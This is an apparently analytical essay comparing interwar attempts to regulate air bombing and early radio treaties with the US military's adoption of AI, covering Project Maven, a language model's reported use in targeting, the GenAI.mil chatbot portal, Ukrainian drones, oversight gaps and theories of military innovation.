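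The conference left the rules for using aircraft and radio in war to a commission of lawyers from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, with military officers as advisers. The commission met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 under the American jurist John Bassett Moore.

The lawyers had to replace the old distinction between defended and undefended towns. An undefended town might contain an arms factory, while the forts around a defended one could not keep bombers out. The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also covered air warfare, therefore judged the target instead of the town. Airmen could bomb only a military objective, meaning something whose destruction would give their side an "obvious military advantage". (Another English version has "distinct" instead of "obvious".)

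The US Army had wanted more freedom than this. Its draft of November 1922 survives with the letter *The Acting Secretary of War (Wainwright) to the Secretary of State*.

| Question | US War Department draft, November 1922 | Commission's rules, February 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| What could airmen bomb near the fighting? | Almost anything within artillery range or on routes up to 100 miles behind enemy lines, except hospitals, churches and similar buildings | Towns close to the land fighting, if the troops or supplies there justified the danger to civilians |
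| What could they bomb elsewhere? | A long list including steel mills, power plants, gasworks, aqueducts and the enemy's parliament | Troops, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport used for military purposes |
| What if civilians were in the way? | Take due care, and avoid harming them "so far as practicable" | Away from the land fighting, do not attack if the result would be indiscriminate bombing of civilians |
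| Could they bomb a town for refusing to hand over supplies? | Yes, if the supplies were for military use | No |

Japan and the Netherlands wanted to prohibit all bombing of towns away from the land fighting. No state ratified the compromise that resulted. In 1927 the British Prime Minister told Parliament that discussing air warfare would complicate the disarmament talks at Geneva (Hansard, 1927). Three years later an air minister said that it had not been possible to get all the powers to agree (Hansard, 1930).

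Some officers also found the rules illogical. A 1934 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute gave the example of a battleship attacking a port. The ship's guns could fire at a military target even though some shells would land in the town, but its seaplane would have to leave the same target alone if its bombs might count as "indiscriminate", a word the rules did not define. The writer thought rules against using weapons effectively on legitimate targets were "foredoomed to disobedience in wartime".

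### Whether the rules excused bombing

Some critics thought the draft was worse than having no rules. The American writer Paul Whitcomb Williams called it "a halfway measure, worse than useless", because it would let governments do under cover of law what they might otherwise hesitate to do. Elbridge Colby, a US Army captain, unintentionally supported this criticism in 1925. He pointed out that airmen only had to aim at a military objective, even if 95 per cent of their bombs landed elsewhere. If those stray bombs also hurt enemy production and morale, that would be a further benefit. The commander would speak only of military objectives and "wave the document as his justification".

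The lawyers who discussed the draft also thought almost entirely about wars in Europe, although Britain had begun policing Iraq from the air in October 1922, two months before the commission met. In 1927 Colby argued that the laws of war need not protect peoples he considered uncivilised.

Garner shared some of these worries, since airmen would largely judge for themselves what they could attack. But he thought imperfect rules might deter some unlawful bombing. Later law partly supports him. In 1977, 54 years after the draft, governments adopted an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions that used a similar test of military advantage and prohibited attacks on civilians.

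The draft's ideas had some influence before that. In June 1938 British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that deliberately bombing civilians was unlawful and that airmen must aim at military objectives they could identify. The RAF largely followed this policy for the first eight months of the war, though it also had military reasons to avoid starting a bombing contest. It relaxed its limits in May 1940, when Germany attacked in the west.

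The critics were right that a rule about aiming offered little protection when crews could not find their targets. But it is hard to show that the draft made governments more willing to bomb. They had already bombed cities in the First World War without such a code, and in 1940 they would probably have found another justification.

### Civil aircraft at Geneva

The League of Nations' disarmament conference opened at Geneva in February 1932. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) explains that many people in Britain supported an international air force because they believed that nothing could stop a bomber and that international law could prevent war. Fear of bombing had made some governments more willing to discuss banning it than they had been in 1907.

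The French delegation warned that a government could turn a civil aircraft into a military one simply by arming it. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) sets out the delegation's plan, under which international bodies would own every transport aircraft above a certain size and let international companies run the routes. The companies would recruit pilots from all the member states, and the League could take over the aircraft in a crisis. National airlines and private owners would keep only small aircraft. France left the size limit blank and admitted that governments might need to limit engine power as well.

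In February 1933 Britain's Anthony Eden said that states could abolish military aviation only if they put civil aviation under international control. *Regulation of Aviation* (Taranaki Daily News, 1933) reports that the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, rejected such control as neither feasible nor desirable for a country with America's geography.

The danger that airliners would be converted into bombers was real but easy to exaggerate. Germany used the Junkers Ju 52, originally an airliner, as a bomber in Spain in 1936, but purpose-built bombers soon replaced it. Converted airliners would have been most dangerous if military aviation had been abolished, because there would have been no fighters to shoot them down.

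Britain created another obstacle by asking to keep bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions. Its proposal passed a first reading in May 1933, but *To Abolish Bombing*, a newspaper report, describes an uproar over the exception. Delegates asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy benefits of civilisation denied to places nearer the capital. China's delegate, Wellington Koo, reminded them what his country had suffered from foreign air raids.

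Germany walked out of the conference that October. In 1934 the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, took a final plan to Paris that would still have allowed bombing on colonial frontiers and against submarines. Time magazine reported that the French foreign minister was not impressed. France had bombers that could reach Berlin or Rome in less than four hours.

Civil aviation was the hardest technical problem at Geneva, but solving it might not have saved the treaty, because France had little reason to give up its bombers once Germany had left the conference and begun to rearm.

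### Why the radio conventions lasted longer

The first international dispute about radio was over the Marconi company's rule that its operators not exchange messages with ships that used other makers' sets, except in emergencies. By the usual account, the German government took offence in 1902, when Marconi stations ignored a German liner carrying the emperor's brother. Germany invited other governments to meet in Berlin in August 1903. Most agreed that coast stations should accept messages from any ship, but Britain and Italy, which had contracts with Marconi, did not.

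A second Berlin conference put the principle into a treaty in November 1906, and nearly thirty states signed, including Britain. The treaty required coast stations to exchange messages with ships whatever equipment either used, and to give distress calls priority. It also set wavelengths for public messages and left others largely to governments. The London convention of July 1912, signed less than three months after the Titanic sank, required ships to exchange messages with each other as well.

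The United States did not ratify the Berlin treaty until 1912, although its laws were already moving in the same direction. The Wireless Ship Act of 1910 required large ocean-going passenger steamers to carry radios that could work with other makers' sets (Kruse 2002, *From Free Privilege to Regulation*).

The radio rules mostly held, although during the First World War enemies jammed and intercepted each other's signals, and governments closed private stations or took them over. States kept the basic system after the war and expanded it in a new convention in 1927.

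Radio users had good reason to follow the rules even without enforcement, because interference spoiled everyone's messages. The five navies off Veracruz in 1914 took turns for this reason, without needing to trust one another. Anyone listening could also hear when a station broke the rules. Each ship that joined the system gave the others another station to relay messages or answer distress calls.

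By contrast, the more faithfully other states observed a ban on bombing, the more a state could gain by secretly keeping bombers, because its enemies would have none to strike back with. The others might not learn of the breach until the first raid, so each government had to worry about being the only one to comply.

Radio rules took away some of the value of the Marconi company's network, and Britain and Italy resisted them in 1903 for that reason. But Marconi's customers gained from being able to reach more ships, and the company could still sell equipment. A state that gave up bombers would have gained nothing comparable unless its enemies gave up theirs too.

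The radio treaties also left naval and military stations almost entirely free, requiring them only to respect distress calls and to avoid interfering with other stations where possible. In 1923 the Commission of Jurists proposed to keep the rule against interference in force during wartime, but added that it did "not apply to the wireless stations of the enemy". The success of the conventions therefore shows that rivals can share a technology in peacetime, but not that they will give up a military advantage.

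### When the window opened and what closed it

States had an opportunity to limit air bombing by 1899, when delegates could describe the weapon well enough to prohibit it. That opportunity had ended by August 1907, when France and Russia rejected renewing the ban and Germany set a condition that could not be met. It may have been fading since the French trials of 1905, so it lasted between six and eight years.

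Working airships, and each power's fear that its rivals would use them, ended the chance of an effective ban on air bombing. Combat played no part, since nobody dropped a bomb from an aeroplane in war until 1911. Airships later proved too vulnerable to be good bombers, but in 1907 they looked valuable enough that France and Germany would not give them up. By the time aeroplanes replaced airships as bombers, no effective ban remained to cover them.

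Fearing bombing, states partly reopened the question of limiting it in 1932 and 1933, but by then they had more to give up. They had airlines and aircraft factories, and some were bombing rebels in their colonies. Britain also had a separate air force that justified its independence largely by what its bombers could do.

Royse would probably say that states never really had a chance to limit air bombing. He argues that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon when doing so put it at a disadvantage, and the votes of 1899 and 1907 fit his view well. But his argument can become circular if the only evidence that a weapon was ineffective is that states agreed to ban it. Poison gas is a harder case for him. Armies used it on a large scale in the First World War, and in 1925 states signed a protocol against using it. The main armies in Europe did not use it on the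 battlefield in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation probably did more than the protocol to restrain them.

A permanent ban in 1899 might have made some difference, because France and Germany would have had to withdraw publicly instead of declining to renew it. But they could have withdrawn with only a year's notice, and both had strong reasons to do so by 1907.

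## Where military AI stands on the same stages

In 1907, France and Germany had military airships but no army had an aeroplane, so progress with flying machines has to be judged separately for each type. Military AI likewise needs separate assessments for at least three types of system. Decision-support systems sort information or propose targets and plans while a person makes the decision. Chatbots help staff to write, summarise and look things up. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

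The table places each of them on the six stages. It uses American dates because the United States publishes more about its programmes than China or Russia does. The last column leaves out defensive guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which has been able to pick out and fire at incoming missiles by itself since about 1980.

| Stage | Decision support | Staff chatbots | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
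| Demonstration | 2017 | by early 2025 | only in part |
| First purchase | by 2018 | 2025 | by 2025, but mostly drones that need an operator |
| First standing organisation | 2018 | early 2026 | due by October 2027 |
| First combat use | by 2024 | none known | none clearly documented |
| Written doctrine | policy only | policy only | policy only |
| Routine dependence | 2026, in at least one command | for office work only | no |

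### Maven, from drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more video and images than they could review. The software detects and identifies objects and points analysts to anything unusual in nearly real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The software relies on computer vision, in which engineers train a program on labelled pictures until it can recognise set categories, such as types of vehicle.

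Politics soon hindered adoption. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recounts that thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against their company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. The Pentagon opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that year. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told Steckler that he asked a House committee for money to experiment with and came out feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes", because members wanted him to justify every line. In October 2022 Congress was holding up a plan to divide Maven among other offices, according to Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. By then the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had replaced the Center. The Pentagon moved that office under its research chief in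 August 2025, and Newsroom America reports that it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

The US military began using AI in combat before it had settled how to organise it. By the usual account, American units in the Middle East were trying Maven's software on drone video by the end of 2017, and used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the current version, the Maven Smart System, which now also includes general language models.

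According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the government, computer vision raised the number of targets staff processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. Steckler, who repeats these figures, does not explain what counted as processing a target, and the official had a stake in the system's reputation.

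More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A better sign of dependence is that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff who have lost the old tools cannot easily go back. But dependence is uneven. The Marine Corps was still extending access across the service in October, after wider licensing took effect on the first of the month (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

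Some commanders have also held back. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of one warship delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using the system in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a single naval officer, blames a lack of doctrine and training. Those doubts were a sounder reason for holding back than the one that led some captains to switch off their radios before 1912.

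Maven took about nine years from 2017 to reach heavy use in a major campaign. The US Navy took twelve years to get from its first test radios in 1902 to the occupation of Veracruz in 1914. But by then every American warship had a radio, while Maven's heaviest known wartime use was at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East.

### Claude in Operation Epic Fury

In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Central Command ran the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, bring together what the press reported about AI's part in it. According to the Washington Post, the command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon data put the campaign at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. (Steckler writes of more than 13,000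 targets, which is not quite the same, because aircraft can strike one target several times.)

These reports are good evidence that a headquarters used a general language model inside its targeting software during a major war, but much weaker evidence of how much the model mattered. Kane and Chaudhry do not say how many of the suggested targets the Americans attacked, or how long a person spent checking each one. Nor do they say whether Claude found new targets or mostly sorted those that analysts and computer vision had already found.

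The pace of the campaign does not settle the question either. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but weapons, sensors and communications had also changed in 23 years. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days averaged about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 targets a day that staff could reportedly process. For most of the campaign, aircraft, weapons or the need for approval probably limited the bombing more than a shortage of targets did.

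Steckler argues that the bombing achieved little strategically, just as huge numbers of sorties had achieved little in Vietnam. When discussing human control over the use of force, he also mentions a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. The military was formally investigating the strike, and Steckler offers no evidence that Maven or Claude proposed the target. Claude was also reportedly used in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is unclear.

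At about the time Central Command was using Claude against Iran, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of it. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In August a federal judge called these actions "illegal and baseless", but the legal fight continued into the autumn.

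In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. If it can switch between them, it could come to depend on language models without depending on any one supplier, much as the US Navy avoided tying itself to Marconi. However, the Navy objected to Marconi's price and his dominance of the market, not to any limits on how it could use his radios.

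### A strategy with deadlines

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". It created a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any rule on testing, contracting or hiring not set by statute. It also required the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, within 30 days of their release. GAO adds that the models were to be free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

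The strategy also named seven "pace-setting projects". By May 2026 the Pentagon had rolled out one of them, a chatbot portal called GenAI.mil, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). But GenAI.mil had opened a month before the strategy appeared, so its launch is weak evidence of whether the deadlines worked. The department was to hold first demonstrations across the projects by July, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that it had missed that date and had said nothing about the projects' status.

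The strategy is an order to move quickly, not a doctrine. It calls for "re-imagining" how the military operates but does not explain how commanders should fight with the new tools.

### A chatbot for three million people

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of about three million service members, civilians and contractors. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force soon adopted it as their preferred AI platform. Its published user numbers do not fit together:

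| When officials or the press gave the number | Number | What it supposedly counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "daily users" |
| early July 2026 | almost 1.7 million | users |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | people who had ever used it |
| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | people who used it nearly every day |
| 24 September 2026 | more than 2 million | users in a single week |

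The June figure comes from Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. It almost certainly counts everyone who had tried the portal, since three months later James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, put near-daily users at about half a million (quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Constantin also treats 80,000 as the portal's number of users at launch, but Mazol used that number for everyone in the department who was using generative AI, mostly models built by military laboratories, when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025.

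*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more users in a week than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, which is impossible if both figures are accurate and current. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number in July. The weekly figure could also count people with more than one account more than once. Based on the lower numbers, more than half of the workforce had tried the portal by September, and about one in six used it nearly every day.

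Most of what they do with it appears to be office work. ChatGPT, added to the portal on 31 August along with Grok, is meant to help with planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. By April staff had built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, but he gave this as an example and did not describe a measured trial.

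All this use is a weak sign of absorption, like the US Navy's heavy radio traffic in 1907. An army that lost its chatbots could still fight in much the same way, though its staff would have more clerical work. That may change as the Pentagon puts the models on its secret and top-secret networks, which Mazol said it would do.

The portal has also run into delays. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would be added, but staff could not use it until nearly seven months later. The January strategy allowed only 30 days for a newly released model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there was not enough computing capacity to run it.

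Programmers have been the first to get written rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction in force since 8 September. Developers remain fully accountable for AI-written code and must treat it as unverified, and a person must approve any change that affects safety or security. The instruction covers how the department writes software, but not how units should use it in battle.

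### Ukraine's drones and their pilots

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on autonomous weapons, because each side changes its drones whenever the other finds a way to stop them. Most are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so crews began connecting the two with a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Engineers also added software so that, once the pilot has picked a target, the drone can steer itself there if the link fails.

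Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. Ukrainian companies also sell software that recognises targets or navigates without satellite signals, but Steckler reports that every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which strongly suggests that its drones still depend on them.

Even limited autonomy can make drones much more effective. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need to launch about 13 or 14 drones to get ten through, instead of 50 to 100. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300 a drone.

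Ukraine has shortened its testing to keep up. Approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average before 2022, and can now take as little as two weeks. Asked about the risk that new equipment would fail, a soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." But the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior commanders resisted first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because both seemed too crude. Russia gained an early advantage before demands from the front changed the commanders' minds.

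The evidence for this rapid cycle is strong, because soldiers' accounts, analysts' work and the equipment itself all support it. The hit rates are less certain, because they come from one report and reaching a target does not always mean destroying it. Steckler notes that the strikes remained imprecise. Claims that groups of drones co-ordinate their own attacks are the most doubtful. The head of The Fourth Law, who had a strong commercial reason to promote swarming, called its state "overstated" in January 2026. But most of Steckler's interviews date from October 2025, and drones may have become more autonomous since.

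### What the United States has bought

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget of its own, so it relied on the services' money and existing contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

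A smaller purchase went much faster. SpektreWorks, a firm that may have only fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, which engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed. It was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler cites LUCAS as an example of quick, cheap production and does not suggest that the drone chooses its own targets.

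In another Pentagon competition, a Ukrainian company with a British partner won by more than ten points. The US Army was in a similar position in 1917, when it chose a British bomber because American industry had no modern design.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive by September. Steckler also notes that rules of engagement for autonomous systems do not yet exist, so a soldier has no official guidance on whether such a machine may fire in self-defence.

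### The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters to bring together the services' scattered work on drones. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", which is a milder demand than the old one for a separate air force.

The latest plan is a one-page memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained. It sets these dates:

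| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial capability |

Initial capability usually means that part of an organisation can begin its work, even if it doesn't have everything it needs. A headquarters could meet that deadline a year and a day after Hegseth's speech and still have few people trained to use autonomous systems.

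The career fields may matter more in the long run, as the law reserving carrier commands for qualified aviators did for American naval aviation. Steckler reports that the enlisted soldiers who fly the Army's drones are paid less than crews of manned aircraft and still do the menial jobs expected of their rank.

Congress could also slow the plan, because it must authorise any new unified combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. The memorandum says that if Congress doesn't pass a law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A headquarters could then open, but it would probably have less control over money and people than Hegseth described.

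### Unfinished oversight

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its term for work on making AI safe and trustworthy, had 64 parts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the October audit, reports that GAO found 29 of them still incomplete in April 2026. The council that co-ordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. During that gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble co-ordinating their share of the plan, and Air Force officials struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing.

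*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon accepted both recommendations. An earlier GAO report had urged the Pentagon to define who belonged to its AI workforce, and recommendations on that workforce were still open in May 2026.

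The audit is strong evidence about one office but much weaker evidence about the whole department. GAO surveyed ten organisations about one each of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI, and warned that the answers did not generalise. Nine of the ten had set up an oversight body or taken steps towards one. One complaint, in a Marine Corps response, was that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the riskiest uses are likely to be.

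In May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its operational testing office and 80 per cent to its budget. Between 1910 and 1912 the US Navy struggled with radio because nobody was responsible for getting ships to use it. The Pentagon, by contrast, now has many people pressing units to use AI but few checking whether it works. This may speed up purchases but give commanders less reason to trust what they receive.

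### Barriers inside the forces

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer at the research organisation GovAI, drew on his own service and on interviews with people from the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. His notes cite at least seven interviewees, but he does not give the total or say how he chose them. He sorts the barriers into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and the need for human approval. He acknowledges that the list fits hardware better than software, because his case study is autonomous drones.

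Steckler's most detailed case is one he took part in. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander said success rates rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. In 2014 the Army began experimenting with Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, as a stopgap to replace a scout helicopter it was retiring. The Shadow was ageing, took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Busy helicopter crews had little attention for it, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. Even so, the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persevering with the idea.

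One disappointed participant's account of one programme cannot show how the whole Army behaves. But it does show a different problem from the one in the history of American naval radio, where officers gave up on equipment too soon. The Army persisted with a failing drone for too long, because its officers earned credit for persistence and had no good way to report the failure. In both cases, the people who knew most about the equipment had little influence over what happened to it.

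*Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) proposes putting AI engineers in ordinary squadrons, where they can see which tasks waste people's time and fix them. Sweeney illustrates the proposal with an imaginary engineer, which doesn't show that it would work. Stanford Hooper's work as the Atlantic Fleet's first radio officer is better evidence, because the fleet's operators improved once someone who understood radio was aboard and had the admiral's backing.

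### China

China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and many of the batteries, motors and cheap chips that other countries' drones need, so it could probably equip a large drone force faster than the United States. It is also training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", according to reports that Steckler cites, which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

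The evidence on China's industry is fairly strong, because American and Ukrainian manufacturers have both struggled to do without Chinese parts, but the evidence on its armed forces is thin. Steckler mentions them only in passing and gives no dates for a first purchase, a standing unit or a written doctrine, so his study is not enough to place China on the six stages. Manufacturing capacity can't stand in for those dates, since France could easily have put radios in its tanks before 1940 and mostly did not. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had far less chance than Ukraine's to learn which of their systems work under fire.

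## What theories of military innovation predict for AI, and where the comparison fails

France could easily have put radios in its tanks before 1940, and Britain led the world in aircraft carriers in 1918. Both then fell behind rivals who made better use of the same inventions. Political scientists have tried to explain such results, and their theories give different answers about AI. Michael Horowitz looks at money and how easily an organisation can change. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think technologies with many uses, such as electricity and AI, take much longer to affect warfare than new weapons do. Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagree about whether civilians or senior officers drive peacetime change.

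Most of these writers drew on carriers, radio or air defence when they built their theories. A good fit with those cases therefore supports the theories less than would a good fit with cases the writers had never studied.

### Money and the ability to reorganise

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption capacity. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require organisational upheaval favour smaller and more flexible ones.

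According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains the spread of nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers by how much money and reorganisation each requires. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so money has been the main barrier. Carriers require both, and most countries have preferred to counter them with submarines and missiles.

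Early radio fits the theory well. Sets were cheap, and the main navies all had them within a few years of one another. Navies took much longer to start directing fleets by radio, which required disciplined operators and a willing admiral. Aeroplanes were also cheap enough for five powers to buy their first ones within about two years, but only three countries built large carrier forces before the Second World War.

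The theory explains much less well why the US Army had so few aeroplanes in 1914. The United States could afford more, and the Army's few fliers were eager to have them, but Congress spent little because Americans felt safe.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response*, found a similar gap in Horowitz's evidence on suicide bombing. In a study of 233 terrorist groups, Horowitz concluded that older groups were less likely to adopt the tactic because they were more set in their ways. They object that he treated every group that did not adopt it as unable to, though some may not have wanted to. He also counted each group's age up to 2006, even if it had broken up long before. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 2001 made it famous.

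When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, the effect of the group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Their measure is crude, as Horowitz replied, because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations. But the distinction between being unable and being unwilling to adopt a weapon matters for AI too, because a country that buys few autonomous weapons may lack the capacity to use them or may see no need for them.

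In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) describes two ways military AI could spread. If it stays close to commercial AI, companies in many countries will be able to copy it, and the first military to use it will not stay ahead for long. If the most valuable uses have no civilian equivalent, such as software that co-ordinates a whole battle, the leaders could keep them secret and hold their advantage. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects most military uses to be close to commercial AI. He adds that merely knowing a certain algorithm exists can help rivals build their own.

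Language models have followed the commercial path so far, since the Pentagon gets them from companies that also sell to the public. Two armed forces with the same model could still get very different results from it. In 2018 Horowitz contrasted Project Maven with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Maven sped up work that analysts already did and threatened nobody's career. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the Navy's decision to buy a drone that refuels crewed aircraft instead of an armed successor to the X-47B. Later events broadly fit this contrast, as Maven is in heavy use while the Replicator programme fell far short of its target for drones.

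Horowitz was writing about systems built for a single task. He thought a system that could work in many fields and write other algorithms would give its first owner a substantial advantage. Today's language models work in many fields and write software, but their makers sell them widely, so no single state has kept that advantage.

### Electricity as the precedent

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for one that has many different uses across an economy, keeps improving, and needs other things to change around it. Electricity qualifies, but the screw does not, because it does only one job even though nearly every industry uses it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors still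 supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 the share was 55 per cent.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that a general-purpose technology improves many military activities at once and raises a country's capacity to produce weapons, but that its largest effects come decades after its invention. They expect countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology to benefit most, because most of the skilled people and investment are in that industry.

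Their history of military electricity shows how broadly electricity affected armed forces. French searchlights lit up the Prussian army outside Paris in 1870. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet had equipment that let one person aim and fire all of a ship's heavy guns. In 1942 the British Army founded a corps to maintain its electrical and mechanical equipment, and three years later the corps had 158,000 members. By 1960 electrical installations made up 30 per cent of the cost of a British warship.

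People at the time were bad at guessing which uses would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

To test the importance of civilian industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained specialists and made good electric mines, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported vital parts. One of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones. To check whether Russia was bad at new technology in general, they also look at submarines, which they do not consider general-purpose. Russia had 18 before the war, and its best boats were as good as foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia's weak electrical industry, more than general backwardness, held back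 its military use of electricity.

The submarine comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. By the usual count, Britain had more than 70 submarines in 1914, about four times as many as Russia. Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines, so its weak industry hurt its submarine force too.

Ding and Dafoe count radio as part of electrification but exclude aircraft, because aircraft engines have few other uses. They admit the boundary is fuzzy and some scholars call aircraft general-purpose. If the distinction greatly affected how quickly militaries adopted a technology, radio should have taken much longer than the aeroplane to reach routine use. It took somewhat longer, about 18 years from Marconi's arrival in Britain compared with about 15 from the Wrights' first flight, and the First World War sped up the aeroplane's adoption.

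The choice of starting dates also exaggerates the difference between radio and submarines. Ding and Dafoe trace radio over 26 years, from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 to the Royal Navy's worldwide network in 1914. They trace submarines over 13 years, from the US Navy's first modern submarine in 1900 to 1913, when all the leading navies had substantial fleets. But they also date the British fleet's first radios to 1900, and counting from that year, radio took only 14 years. If the count for submarines began with the first electrically driven ones in the mid-1880s, they would have taken nearly 30 years.

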